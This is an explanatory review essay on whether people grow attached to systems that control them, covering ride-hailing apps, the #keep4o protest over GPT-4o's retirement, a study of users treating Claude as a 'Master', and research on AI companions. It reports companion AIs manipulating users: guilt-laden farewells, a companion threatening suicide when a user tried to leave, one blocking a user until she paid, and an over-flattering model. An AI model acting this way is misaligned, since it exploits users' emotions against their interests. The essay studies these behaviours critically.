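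Cameron reports that most people in app-based work enjoy it or at least consider it better than their alternatives. Preferring the work doesn't imply enjoying it, since a driver whose only other offer is a night shift in a warehouse may prefer the app but dislike both jobs. The drivers available for a long study also tend to be those who haven't quit, just as the Lund speed-limiter trial lost some of its fastest drivers. Interviews, even over many years, can't establish what share of all drivers are content.

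### The cage and the small choices

Other researchers describe the same kind of management as a trap. In *Remanufacturing Consent*, Cameron contrasts the enjoyment of the drivers she studied with Rahman's image of an "invisible cage" and with Kellogg and colleagues' description of algorithmic control as all-encompassing and opaque. In *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, Dubal (2023) argues that data collection and automated decisions at work affect a growing number of low-income and minority workers in the United States in ways that go well beyond privacy. Her title refers to the use of software to pay people different rates for similar work.

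The two descriptions are largely compatible. "Cage" describes what the company can do to a worker, and "consent" describes how the worker feels and acts. A driver can enjoy deciding which trips to accept while the company changes the formula behind the fares. Cameron herself calls ride-hailing a "good bad job" because its attractions can hide structural problems such as insecurity. *Selling the self* (Cameron, Conzon and Lam, 2025) is about why platforms keep attracting people with a promise of entrepreneurship that seldom matches the actual work.

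The disagreement is about how much the drivers' contentment should count. On the cage view, the control partly produces this contentment. A driver who can't change the rules may come to see them more favourably, as research on rationalization would predict, and her small daily decisions may keep her from noticing how little she can change. But drivers know things about their own lives that an outside critic doesn't. Someone who looks after a sick parent may be right to value the freedom to log off at any moment above everything else.

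Cameron also considers this consent more fragile than it is in older theories of the workplace, because a platform can change its algorithm at will and drivers have no fixed commitment to stay. A driver may spend a year learning when to accept trips, only for an update to make that skill useless. If she enjoyed the job because she was good at beating the system, she could stop enjoying it even if her average pay stayed the same. A driver who works only for the money would hardly notice the update.

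The loan officers who altered the data they gave to an AI wanted to regain influence over lending decisions that it had taken over, according to a study by Strich and colleagues. This outwardly resembles the deviance tactics Cameron describes among drivers who manipulate the app, but it may be much more harmful to the bank. A driver who waits for a higher fare still delivers a passenger, while a loan officer who adjusts an applicant's figures may produce a loan that the bank would have refused. The adjustment also corrupts the records the bank would need to find out whether its AI works.

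The officers apparently wanted back some of the discretion they had lost to the system, so their behaviour is hard to read as fondness for it. They may still have liked parts of it, since a person can welcome an AI that handles the routine cases yet falsify an entry in the one case where she is sure it is wrong. An official way to challenge decisions would help show what officers wanted, because those who only wanted to correct occasional mistakes would use it, while those who wanted their old role back would probably keep altering the data.

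Similar changes, made one at a time, could show what a contented ride-hailing driver likes about her work. The table lists some that a platform or a researcher could try.

| What she may like | Change to her situation | What she would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| The income | A rival app pays more under the same rules | Switch to the rival |
| Choosing her hours | The app requires fixed shifts at the same pay | Leave, or look for other work |
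| The small choices during a shift | The app assigns every trip at the same pay | Stay, but enjoy the work less |
| Having the app narrow her choices | The app offers a full list of nearby trips to pick from | Turn the offer down |

Only the last row concerns the restriction itself, and even there the driver's reason matters. She may turn down the full list because reading it in traffic is tiring and the app usually picks well enough. In that case, she values the restriction because it saves effort, just as Nadia values a blocker because it helps her sleep.

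## What counts as attachment, and what withdrawn chatbots show

A ride-hailing driver who lets the app pick her trips may value the effort it saves without feeling anything for the app. Attachment would be a bond with the app itself. Psychologists developed the idea by studying young children and their caregivers, and have since applied it to adult couples, celebrities and objects. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) lists four markers:

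- **Seeking closeness:** wanting to stay near the object or in contact with it.
- **Safe haven:** turning to it for comfort when upset.
- **Secure base:** drawing enough confidence from it to explore and pursue goals independently.
- **Separation distress:** feeling grief or longing when it is gone.

Researchers disagree about how many of these markers a bond with an AI has to meet. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) takes the strict view that a bond without the safe haven and the secure base is not attachment, however close it seems. *Human-AI attachment*, a review, describes other scholars who also want to keep the classic definition. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, argue that a theory about human partners may not fit bonds with software very well. A clear advantage of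 the strict view is that it does not count distress alone as attachment. Distress is the easiest marker to observe, but people are also distressed when they lose money.

### Liking, habit, switching costs and ownership

A person may be sorry to lose a system without being attached to it. If she merely liked it, a better one should cheer her up. If she had a habit of opening it every evening, the urge should weaken after some weeks of doing something else. She may face switching costs, such as learning a new program, which would disappear if someone did the work for her. Or she may overvalue it because it is hers, an ownership effect that economists have found even with coffee mugs. If she is attached to it, she should still be upset even if someone gave her an equally good substitute, moved all her files and paid her for the trouble.

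Two invented cases show how hard the markers can be to apply. Joan had a speed limiter in her car for six months and misses it. Daniel talked to a chatbot every evening until the company withdrew the model.

| Marker | Joan and the limiter | Daniel and the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking closeness | Has looked up the price of a new one | Rereads old conversations most nights |
| Safe haven | Felt calmer with it in traffic, but never turned to it after a bad day | Talked to it whenever he was upset |
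| Secure base | Drove in unfamiliar cities because it kept her within the limit | Rehearsed difficult phone calls with it, then made them |
| Separation distress | Was uneasy at the wheel for a few weeks | Cried when it went, and still misses it |

Joan shows about three of the four markers, since the limiter gave her confidence and she wants it back. But if any maker's limiter would do, she isn't attached to this one. The Ghent trial can't show whether real drivers are attached to a particular device, because nobody offered the owners who kept their pedals a different device that did the same job.

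Daniel shows all four, but it is hard to say what he is attached to. A chatbot model runs as many copies on many machines, so there is no single original to miss. He may be attached to a character that took shape over months of conversation, which might survive a move to another model, or to one model's way of talking, which would be lost in the move. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, quotes a user who took the second view of a companion that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o: "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

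### Measuring attachment to AI

Some questionnaires adapt scales designed for human relationships. One, by Yang and Oshio, measures anxiety and avoidance towards an AI, and another, by Hu and colleagues, asks about the four markers. Chen and colleagues started instead from interviews with 52 people in China who already used AI for emotional conversation. Thirty-five called the AI a romantic partner and 17 a friend.

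In the interviews, 33 people (63%) described feeling bad when the AI was unavailable or lost its memory, and 20 (38%) said they confided in it when they were upset. Ten said they would retrain it from scratch if they lost it. Distress may look more common than comfort-seeking partly because the interviewers asked how people would feel if the AI forgot them. Many interviewees spoke of the AI as conscious, and some of them also said they knew it was a program.

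The researchers turned these accounts into a 20-item questionnaire, the Human–AI Affective Bonding Inventory, and tested it on 673 Chinese users. It has four parts: emotional realism (feeling that the bond is genuine), separation anxiety, emotional investment (confiding and sharing) and romantic intimacy. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who called their AI a tool or assistant averaged 2.23, those who called it a confidant averaged 3.59, and those who called it a friend, partner or relative averaged 4.17. This large difference is predictable, because someone who has just described an AI as her partner will probably agree that she feels close to it.

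Scores correlated more strongly with the share of a person's conversations that were emotional (*r* = 0.44) than with the time spent each day (*r* = 0.27). Daily time accounts for only about 7% of the variation in scores, so heavy use is a poor sign of a bond.

The inventory has two weaknesses as a test of attachment. None of its four parts covers the secure base, so a high score would not establish attachment under the strict definition. The researchers also dropped every reverse-worded item because those items grouped together statistically. Without them, a person who tends to agree with any statement will seem more bonded than she is.

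Attachment can also grow while a relationship gets worse. In a month-long experiment, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship with its users. It measured separation distress by how sad people felt each week when the conversation ended. Relationship-seeking AI raised this distress by about 6 percentage points, and it kept rising over the month even as the quality of the relationship declined. A company that tracked only satisfaction ratings might conclude that its users were losing interest even though they were finding it harder to leave.

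### The trial by OpenAI and MIT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to have conversations that were personal, non-personal or on any topic. A questionnaire on emotional dependence measured how distressed people felt when separated from the chatbot and how much they needed it. After the first week, the average score was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

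People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were more emotionally dependent on it at the end of the trial, even allowing for how dependent they had been early on. They were also lonelier and socialised less. The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so longer conversations may have made people dependent, growing dependence may have led people to talk longer, or a lonely month could have caused both. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. The heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

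The link between time and dependence was stronger for people with non-personal topics, such as how history shaped modern technology, than for those who chose their own. This suggests that the questionnaire's questions about how much people need the chatbot capture practical need as well as an emotional bond.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, report a result from the same trial that is relevant to the safe haven. After a month of personal conversations, people's preference for discussing personal issues with a human fell by 10.3%, and their preference for discussing them with an AI rose by 11.6%. Among people assigned non-personal topics, neither preference changed much. Because the researchers assigned the topics at random, this is better evidence of cause and effect than the findings on heavy use, though people may not act on the preferences they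 report.

When Fang and colleagues compared people with equal amounts of use, those assigned personal topics still ended up slightly less emotionally dependent than those who chose their own. Turning to a chatbot for comfort and feeling distress without it may therefore develop separately. The comparison is less reliable than it seems, because the assigned topic also affected how long people talked.

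### Taking a chatbot away

Most questionnaires ask people to imagine or recall a separation. When a company withdraws a chatbot, all its users lose it at once, including those who would never have left. This resembles the end of a speed-limiter trial, when researchers switch off the limiters, but there are no measurements from before the withdrawal and no comparison group. Researchers also usually hear only from users who choose to speak.

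In 2023, the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play. The app still worked, but some users felt that their companion had died, according to a case study that Lai cites. When another app, Soulmate, shut down, some users tried to recreate their companion on a different service, while others saw theirs as irreplaceable and grieved for it. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) compares such losses to bereavement and notes that people often turn to AI companions when other people don't meet their need for closeness.

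GPT-4o was a general assistant, and far more people used it. OpenAI launched it in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update that had made the model too flattering. On August 7, 2025, it made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands protested, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers.

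Paying customers did not get back full control over which model they talked to. In late September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whatever the user had selected. People who went to GPT-4o for comfort could therefore be moved to another model during the conversations they wanted it for.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said it had restored the model because some paying users needed time to adapt their work and preferred its "conversational style and warmth", and that newer models now let people adjust such qualities. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that is a percentage of all ChatGPT users, it understates the model's popularity among people who could choose it, because free users couldn't.

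OpenAI also faced nearly a dozen lawsuits alleging that heavy use of GPT-4o had led people into delusions or suicidal thoughts, according to Futurism's *As OpenAI Pulls Down the Controversial GPT-4o*. Some users offered to sign waivers if the company would keep the model available.

Business, enterprise and education customers could use GPT-4o in custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers could still use some versions through OpenAI's programming interface. The campaign to save GPT-4o was still going eight months after the retirement, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), in the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. The oldest developer version was due to close on October 23. One campaigner proposed that OpenAI release the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that it would survive if the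 company stopped running it.

Individual accounts contain most of the markers of attachment. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI retires ChatGPT-4o, leaving loyal users grappling with loss* describes a woman, Rae, who began asking the chatbot about diet and skincare after a divorce. She gave it a name and later held an online wedding with it. Before OpenAI retired the model, she saved their last exchanges and moved to a platform she had built, where her companion seemed different, like someone back from a long trip. Other users said the model had helped them take small social steps, which is the closest these accounts come to describing a secure base.

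Some of the loss was practical. One creative professional in Lai's study called the sudden removal a "huge blow to business". Someone who has spent months learning how to get good work out of a model has to redo some of that learning when they switch to another. They can be furious at losing the old model without being emotionally attached to it.

### What users wrote about the loss

Lai collected 1,482 English-language posts with the #keep4o hashtag from August 6 to 14, 2025, and two coders read them all. About 27% expressed relational attachment, such as calling GPT-4o a friend, and 13% expressed practical dependence. Both figures include the 6% that expressed both. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and the ten most active wrote 28% of them, so the percentages describe committed protesters, and we can't use them to estimate how common attachment was among GPT-4o's users.

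Lai also tested whether losing a choice turned private grief into a protest about rights. Lai used a computer to search the posts for phrases about lost choice, words about rights, and words about grief or betrayal.

| Strongest language about lost choice | Posts | Also used rights language | Also used language of grief or betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or only implied ("without warning") | 1,410 | 14.9% | 13.6% |
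| Explicit ("can't choose") | 41 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Coercive ("forced") | 31 | 51.6% | 12.9% |

Posts with explicit or coercive language were about twice as likely as the rest to mention rights (risk ratio 2.05, 95% confidence interval 1.42 to 2.97). They were not clearly more likely to express grief or betrayal (1.12, 0.64 to 1.96). When Lai included implied losses of choice, the ratios were 1.85 for rights and 1.44 for grief or betrayal, and their intervals overlapped widely. The evidence that loss of choice is linked specifically to talk of rights is therefore weak. The intervals are probably also too narrow, because the calculation treats posts by the same person as independent.

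In the table, the doubling comes entirely from the 31 coercive posts, 16 of which used rights language. Part of that may be because Lai's word lists overlap. She meant to keep them separate, but her examples of coercive language include "removed without consent" and her examples of rights language include "consent", so a post with the first phrase would count as both. If six of the 16 posts counted as rights language only because of the word "consent", the rate would drop from 52% to 32%, which is still about double the rate elsewhere.

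Removing the shared word would not fully solve the problem, because "you forced this on us" and "we had a right to choose" are nearly the same complaint and are likely to appear together anyway. The word list also matched only about a tenth of the posts in which human coders saw a loss of choice, so the comparison group contains hundreds of posts that belong in the other group. The coders labelled every post for both lost choice and rights. Repeating the analysis with their labels would be a better test, though it could not separate two ideas that overlap in meaning.

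### A larger study of the same movement

Wu studied 61,846 posts written in 38 languages by 6,270 accounts from August 2025 to March 2026. A language model, GPT-4o mini, sorted them by the reasons people gave and the demands they made. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it, 37% mentioned trust, comfort or the loss of a relationship, 31% the way it talked, and 29% users' rights.

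The reasons varied with the demand, as these figures show.

| Demand | Posts | Gave a relational reason | Gave a rights reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore or keep access | 11,613 | 24.7% | 24.7% |
| Hold the company accountable | 12,748 | 8.9% | 37.9% |
| Give users more control | 5,463 | 10.7% | 50.4% |
| Stop stigmatising users | 3,563 | 38.1% | 15.6% |

People who wanted the model back were as likely to mention the relationship as their rights. People who demanded accountability or more control mentioned rights far more often than the relationship, which fits Lai's account. People who objected to stigma, or who made broader demands about the rights and welfare of users or AI, mentioned the relationship far more often than rights. Wu's data also cover eight months instead of nine days.

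The study has some of the same weaknesses as Lai's. A demand for more control and a reason based on the right to choose overlap almost by definition. The coding scheme also allowed at most two reasons per post, so any third reason would be dropped, which could make relational and rights reasons look more separate than they are. On a sample of 200 posts, a human and five language models agreed fairly well about reasons, but Wu has not yet tested the coding of demands this way.

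### Were the newer models less empathetic?

Many protesters said the newer models were cold. If that was true, they may simply have preferred a better product. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) compared GPT-4o with two later models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. Each model went five times through 14 scripted conversations on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and self-harm. Another language model scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

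| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Detecting a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The small differences in empathy were not statistically significant. The newer models were better at detecting danger but worse at withholding advice that should come from a professional. In a conversation with a self-harming minor, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for crisis detection in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8.

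Keeman and Keeman go further than their results allow when they conclude that users mistook a change in safety behaviour for a loss of empathy. They tested the models through the developer interface, in ten-turn conversations with no prior history, and they used GPT-5-mini instead of the full GPT-5. A user who had shared jokes with the model for a year might notice differences in rhythm or humour that an empathy score doesn't measure. OpenAI acknowledged that some people preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

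A blind test could help explain what people missed. Researchers could give former GPT-4o users two unlabelled chatbots with the same saved memories, one running GPT-4o and the other a newer model. Users who reliably preferred GPT-4o would be responding to something in how it talks. If they couldn't tell the two apart but were still unhappy with whichever they believed was new, their attachment would depend on which model they thought they were using.

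### Attached to the model, angry at the provider

The #keep4o protesters felt affection for the model and blamed OpenAI. In one post that Lai reproduces, a user asked people not to hate GPT-5: "It's not its fault that OpenAI is greedy." Another user, quoted in Futurism's *ChatGPT Users Are Crashing Out Because OpenAI Is Retiring the Model*, called GPT-4o part of "my routine, my peace, my emotional balance", and someone else announced that they were cancelling their subscription. The Hans India's *Users mourn the loss of their 'romantic' companion as OpenAI retires GPT-4o* reports that some fans in China wrote to OpenAI's investors to complain.

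OpenAI restricted these users' choices by removing the model and by switching models during emotional conversations, and few users seem to have grown more attached to the company as a result. Reactance may explain some of the longing for GPT-4o, particularly after the first protest succeeded, but it can't easily explain why Rae held a wedding with the chatbot before OpenAI removed it.

Public protest is an unreliable measure of how many people felt attached, because some users may exaggerate their grief for an audience and others may hide it. On July 15, 2026, at least two major Chinese platforms removed companion characters that users had created, as new national rules on human-like AI took effect. *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (姜, 2026), a feature based on interviews with more than ten users, describes a restaurant owner who told nobody about her companion and fell asleep at night rereading their conversations.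 Users who campaigned against the platforms, by contrast, insisted that they had no emotional dependence and were defending their digital intellectual property.

People's requests may reveal more than their descriptions of their feelings. Users who only missed GPT-4o would be satisfied if OpenAI brought it back, but those who also resented the company's power to remove it would want a copy that OpenAI could not withdraw. By March 2026, 976 posts in Wu's study had asked for long-term preservation or a way to run the model independently, about a twelfth as many as had asked OpenAI to restore or keep access.

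## Attachment to systems that direct people or discourage them from leaving

Chatbots that people treat as a master or a parent, and AI companions whose messages make it hard to end the relationship, may be better examples of attachment to a controlling system than GPT-4o. GPT-4o mostly did not restrict its users' choices, and they blamed OpenAI for taking it away.

### Users who put an AI in charge

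Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for people who gave an AI authority over them. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

AI models, not researchers, read the conversations. A small model first discarded clearly irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations, leaving about 110,000. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of these from "none" to "severe" on seven scales. Three scales covered the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The other four covered conditions that might make such distortion more likely: the user's vulnerability and the three patterns in the table. The rates come from Anthropic's summary of the study, and the last column applies them to the whole sample.

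| Pattern | What counts as severe | Severe cases | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority projection | Treating the AI as a master, parent or god | 1 in 3,900 | 385 |
| Reliance and dependency | Being unable to function without the AI | 1 in 2,500 | 600 |
| Attachment | Having an identity or sense of worth bound up with the AI | 1 in 1,200 | 1,250 |

A user's messages counted as authority projection only if they explicitly placed the AI above the user. "You know better than me" counted, but repeated requests for advice did not. In severe cases, users called the AI "Master" or "Daddy", asked its permission to go to sleep, or described themselves as its property.

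Severe cases are so rare that if the classifier wrongly marked 1 ordinary conversation in 10,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up about 40% of the severe authority cases. The researchers compared its ratings with one person's ratings of 50 conversations on all seven scales. The two matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level of each other 96% of the time. But even a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". Fifty conversations are also too few to detect an error rate as low as 1 in 10,000.

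The results contain some obvious mistakes. When the researchers sorted 539 conversations with moderate or severe authority projection by the role that users gave the AI, the most common role was expert or mentor. The second most common was servant, even though the classifier's instructions told it to ignore cases where users put themselves above the AI. Other conversations involved role-play, and a person who calls a chatbot "Master" in a game may ignore its advice about money.

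The rates are also per conversation, not per user. Someone who starts 50 conversations a week is far more likely to appear in the sample than someone who starts one, so the share of users who treat Claude as a master could be quite different from 1 in 3,900.

### Whether obedience and affection go together

Sharma and colleagues give no figures for how often the same users both deferred to Claude and loved it. Evidence of such an overlap would make the study more informative about attachment to a controlling system. Their attachment scale also makes an overlap harder to see, because it covers only bonds with the AI as a friend, partner or other equal. A user who writes "You're the expert, tell me what to do" scores "none" for attachment unless she also expresses a bond of that kind.

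The researchers' descriptions of typical conversations suggest that some involved both severe authority projection and severe attachment. In one group, users addressed the AI as a parent or husband and asked its permission for everyday activities. In another, users wrote that they couldn't live without their "Master". If severe authority projection and severe attachment were unrelated, the whole sample would probably contain no conversation with both (1.5 million ÷ 3,900 ÷ 1,200 is about 0.3). However, a language model wrote the descriptions, and Sharma and colleagues warn that such summaries were not always faithful to the conversations. Anthropic could measure the overlap by counting labels it already has.

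Even a large overlap wouldn't show that authority creates attachment. A lonely person may become attached to Claude first and then defer to it, as people sometimes defer to a partner they admire. Another person may want her decisions made for her and grow fond of whatever makes them. A crisis such as a divorce could also lead to both attachment and deference.

A single conversation isn't enough to distinguish between these possibilities, because it doesn't show what the user was like before or what she did afterwards. The researchers therefore mostly measured the *potential* for harm. If Claude drafts a message ending a relationship, for example, sending it may turn out to be a good decision, and a user who regrets sending it may never return to the conversation to say so.

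### How users rated these conversations

Users can give Claude's replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, about 80% of the ratings were positive. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions had above-average approval. Approval was below average when users had apparently acted against their own values or adopted value judgments that weren't their own, but it stayed above average when they had apparently adopted false beliefs.

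These ratings don't clearly show that people enjoy being told what to do until they regret it. The low ratings are partly a product of the method, since expressions of regret were one of the main signs that users had acted against their values. The researchers also compared ratings only for the three kinds of distortion, not for authority projection or attachment. Users may like a reply because it makes a decision for them or because it takes their side in a dispute.

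Training chatbots on such approval ratings could make them more controlling. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 360 invented conversations and a preference model, which scores replies so that a chatbot can learn to give better ones. In one conversation, a tired user with a report to finish asks the AI to decide what to do next. The preference model scored a list of orders well above similar advice that left the decision to the user. Across all 360 conversations, however, selecting replies by score did not much change how common potentially disempowering replies were.

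Claude did not remove any of these users' options. Anthropic describes them as giving up control voluntarily, and someone who asks Claude for permission to eat can still eat if it says no. Their situation is more like using a website blocker than driving with a court-ordered speed limiter.

Some users seemed to want to be controlled for its own sake, since they asked the AI to "command" or "discipline" them. A good test would be whether they follow orders they dislike. A user who follows Claude's instructions only when they suit her still makes her own decisions, but she has handed over much more control if she gives up a friendship she values because Claude told her to.

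### Companions that resist a break-up

Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had begun a romantic relationship with an AI as young adults, 13 of whom also shared excerpts from their chats. Many of the companions' messages expressed needs that only the user could meet. One woman's companion kept asking whether she really loved it, however often she swore that she did. When a student wrote that he was tired of studying, his companion replied that it was afraid he would stop talking to it once his life improved.

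Some AI companions made affection conditional. One woman's AI boyfriend blocked her after arguments, and she had to work to win him back. The arguments used up her free messages, so she had to pay for more.

In the most extreme case, an AI companion criticised a woman's dress and told her to change before she went to a party. When she tried to end the relationship, it sent messages threatening suicide. She did end it, but the experience left her afraid to try another relationship with an AI.

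Chen and Hiniker argue that companies design companions to hold on to users because they profit from continued use. This is plausible when an argument with a companion leads to a request for payment. It is less clear for the suicide threat, because a user had based that companion on a book character with a mental illness, and its possessiveness may have come from the story. Interviews with users can't establish what a company intended.

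Most of these companions made leaving more painful without preventing it. Users could delete the app, and six of the 16 relationships had ended. The AI boyfriend that blocked its user came closest to restricting choice, because it cut off the conversation she wanted.

The participants mostly loved their companions for reasons unrelated to control. They valued companions that remembered small details, took their side and were always available. The woman whose companion threatened suicide had started the relationship when it still seemed like a gentleman, so her affection came before its controlling behavior, and that behavior made her want to leave. Another woman stayed with a companion that was jealous of her human boyfriend, but she disliked the jealousy. The study can't show how common any of this is, because it had only 16 participants and some of them had already posted publicly about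 their relationships.

### Staying out of guilt or for lack of anything better

People may also stay with an AI companion because they would feel guilty about leaving. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts about teenagers' over-reliance on AI companions. Some posters felt guilt, obligation or grief even though they knew the AI was artificial. The researchers used a language model to guess which posts came from teenagers, but did not verify anyone's age. Their search also favoured posts that mentioned both attachment and distress, so the study can't show how common these feelings are among teenagers who use companions.

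Guilt and attachment can both keep a person in a relationship, but they should lead to different reactions if it ends through no fault of their own. Suppose Maya opens an app every night because she will otherwise wake to messages about how lonely her companion was. If the company closed the app, she might be relieved, whereas she would miss the companion if she were attached to it.

Others stay because they have no good alternative. In *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), Vecchione, Ye and colleagues studied 18 American adults who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. Some couldn't afford therapy, and others didn't want to burden their friends. They worried about becoming dependent, but many kept using the chatbots. One wished for a person to talk to instead.

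Vecchione and colleagues describe this as constrained choice. In a company's records, it could look the same as devotion, since both lead people to come back every evening. Offering these users free sessions with a good therapist would help tell the two apart. Those who had been using the chatbot as a substitute for therapy would probably use it much less, while those attached to it would be more likely to keep talking to it.

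### Manipulative farewells

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas, Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan-Uğuralp examined how six popular companion apps replied to 1,200 farewells from users. They found that more than a third of the replies were manipulative. Some appealed to guilt, and others hinted at something the user would miss by leaving.

The researchers then tested such replies in experiments with about 3,300 American adults. Manipulative replies increased people's activity after they said goodbye by up to 14 times. The increase is so large partly because people usually write very little after saying goodbye. Curiosity and anger, but not enjoyment, explained why people stayed longer. Anger can prolong a conversation because people stay to object.

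The same tactics made people feel manipulated, and made them more inclined to stop using the app and more likely to criticise it to others. People reacted worst to needy and coercive replies.

These participants had not known the companion for months. Someone with a long-standing bond might forgive a needy message or find it much harder to ignore. The experiments also measured whether people intended to quit, and many people who intend to quit an app keep using it.

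### Does control create the bond?

The evidence so far suggests that people become attached to some AI systems despite being controlled by them. But the control itself may create or strengthen the attachment. The psychologists Donald Dutton and Susan Painter proposed in 1981 that this can happen in abusive relationships, and called it traumatic bonding.

In their theory, one person must have much more power than the other and must alternate between treating her badly and treating her well. The imbalance of power makes the victim think less of herself and feel that she needs her abuser. When the abuse pauses, her relief coincides with the abuser's kindness, so she associates him with both. Because she can't predict when the next good period will come, she keeps hoping for it.

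Dutton and Painter tested the theory in a 1993 study of 75 women who had recently left abusive partners. Six months later, the women's attachment to their former partners had fallen by only about 27%. The severity of the abuse, how intermittent it was and the imbalance of power together accounted for 55% of the variation in attachment at that point. The association is strong, but the women were describing relationships that had already ended. Those who still felt attached may have remembered more of the good periods, which would make the abuse seem more intermittent.

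An automated system could meet one or both conditions, as the table shows.

| System | Unequal power | Alternating good and bad treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Court-ordered speed limiter | Yes, through the court | No, it responds to speeding in the same way every time |
| Ride-hailing app | Yes, it sets fares and can remove drivers | Partly, since good and bad fares can be hard to predict |
| Chatbot that a user calls "Master" | Only as much as the user gives it | Not usually |
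| Companion that argues and makes up | Only if the user feels unable to leave | Yes |

The AI companion is the closest match to an abusive loved one, because the same character both hurts and comforts the user. But the user can delete it, and it can't injure her or take her money by force. A ride-hailing app has more power over a driver, but a low fare is very different from abuse by a loved one.

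Unpredictable rewards can also keep people using a system without making them attached to it. A gambler may spend all night at a slot machine because the next spin might win, and then happily move to another machine. A driver who keeps a ride-hailing app open in the hope of a better fare may feel no attachment to the app.

Nobody seems to have tested whether traumatic bonding occurs with an automated system. Chen and Hiniker compare some companions' behaviour with that of abusive partners, but they did not measure whether worse treatment led to stronger attachment. In the cases they describe, the woman whose AI boyfriend blocked her after arguments was still in the relationship, as the theory would predict, but the woman whose companion threatened suicide had left.

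### The trouble with "Stockholm syndrome"

People who seem fond of something that controls them are often said to have "Stockholm syndrome". The term comes from a 1973 bank robbery in Stockholm, in which four employees were held hostage for days and some of them came to sympathise with their captors. The psychiatrist Nils Bejerot, who advised the police, explained this sympathy as a psychological reaction to captivity.

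One hostage, Kristin Enmark, told the Swedish prime minister by phone that she trusted the robbers more than the police. Her view may have been reasonable, since a police assault on the bank could have killed her. A 2008 review by Namnyak and colleagues found no accepted criteria for diagnosing Stockholm syndrome and little academic research on it. Most descriptions came from the press, which is more likely to report on a hostage who likes her captor than on one who hates him.

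The label "Stockholm syndrome" is even less useful for automated systems. It doesn't identify a cause that researchers could test, and it can make any favourable opinion look like a symptom. If a driver likes her speed limiter because it has saved her from fines, using the label dismisses a good reason without examining it.

### The missing experiment

Researchers could test whether control creates attachment by comparing two versions of a system that differ only in whether people can refuse its decisions. For example, they could randomly assign 800 volunteers to spend two months with one of two versions of a chatbot coach that helps people plan their evenings. In one version, the coach suggests an activity, such as a walk or an hour of reading, and the user can choose a different one. In the other, the coach chooses the activity, and the user's other apps stay locked until she has finished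 it. Both versions would have the same name, voice, memory and friendliness.

Everyone would talk to the coach for 15 minutes a day, because people may become more attached to a system just by spending more time with it. Comparing people who happened to use it for the same amount of time, as in the trial by OpenAI and MIT, would be less reliable, because someone who chooses to spend an hour a day with a coach that locks her phone is probably unusual to begin with.

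People in the free group might also like the coach more because they ended up with better activities. To rule this out, the researchers could pair each person in the restricted group with someone in the free group who has similar tastes, and give both the same activities. If Priya, in the free group, chooses a walk on Monday, the coach would then assign a walk to Tom, who is paired with her in the restricted group.

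After two months, the researchers would take the coach away, as everyone had been told in advance, unless the person paid to keep it. Those who didn't pay would be offered an equally good replacement with a different name and voice and all of their records. People who paid to keep the old coach, or who still missed it weeks after switching, would show better evidence of attachment than people who only said they liked it.

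People who kept the old coach could also choose whether it continued to lock their apps. This choice would distinguish attachment to the coach from liking the restriction. If Tom paid to keep the coach but turned off the lock, he would be attached to it despite the control.

The main explanations predict different results for the restricted group compared with the free group.

| Explanation | While the coach is in use | After it is taken away |
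|---|---|---|
| Control creates a bond | More attached | Miss the old coach more, even with a replacement |
| Rationalization | Think better of the coach | Their good opinion fades |
| Reactance | Resent the coach | More relieved to lose it |
| Dependence without attachment | No more attached | Plan worse alone, but do well with a replacement |
| Control makes no difference | Equally attached | Miss it equally |

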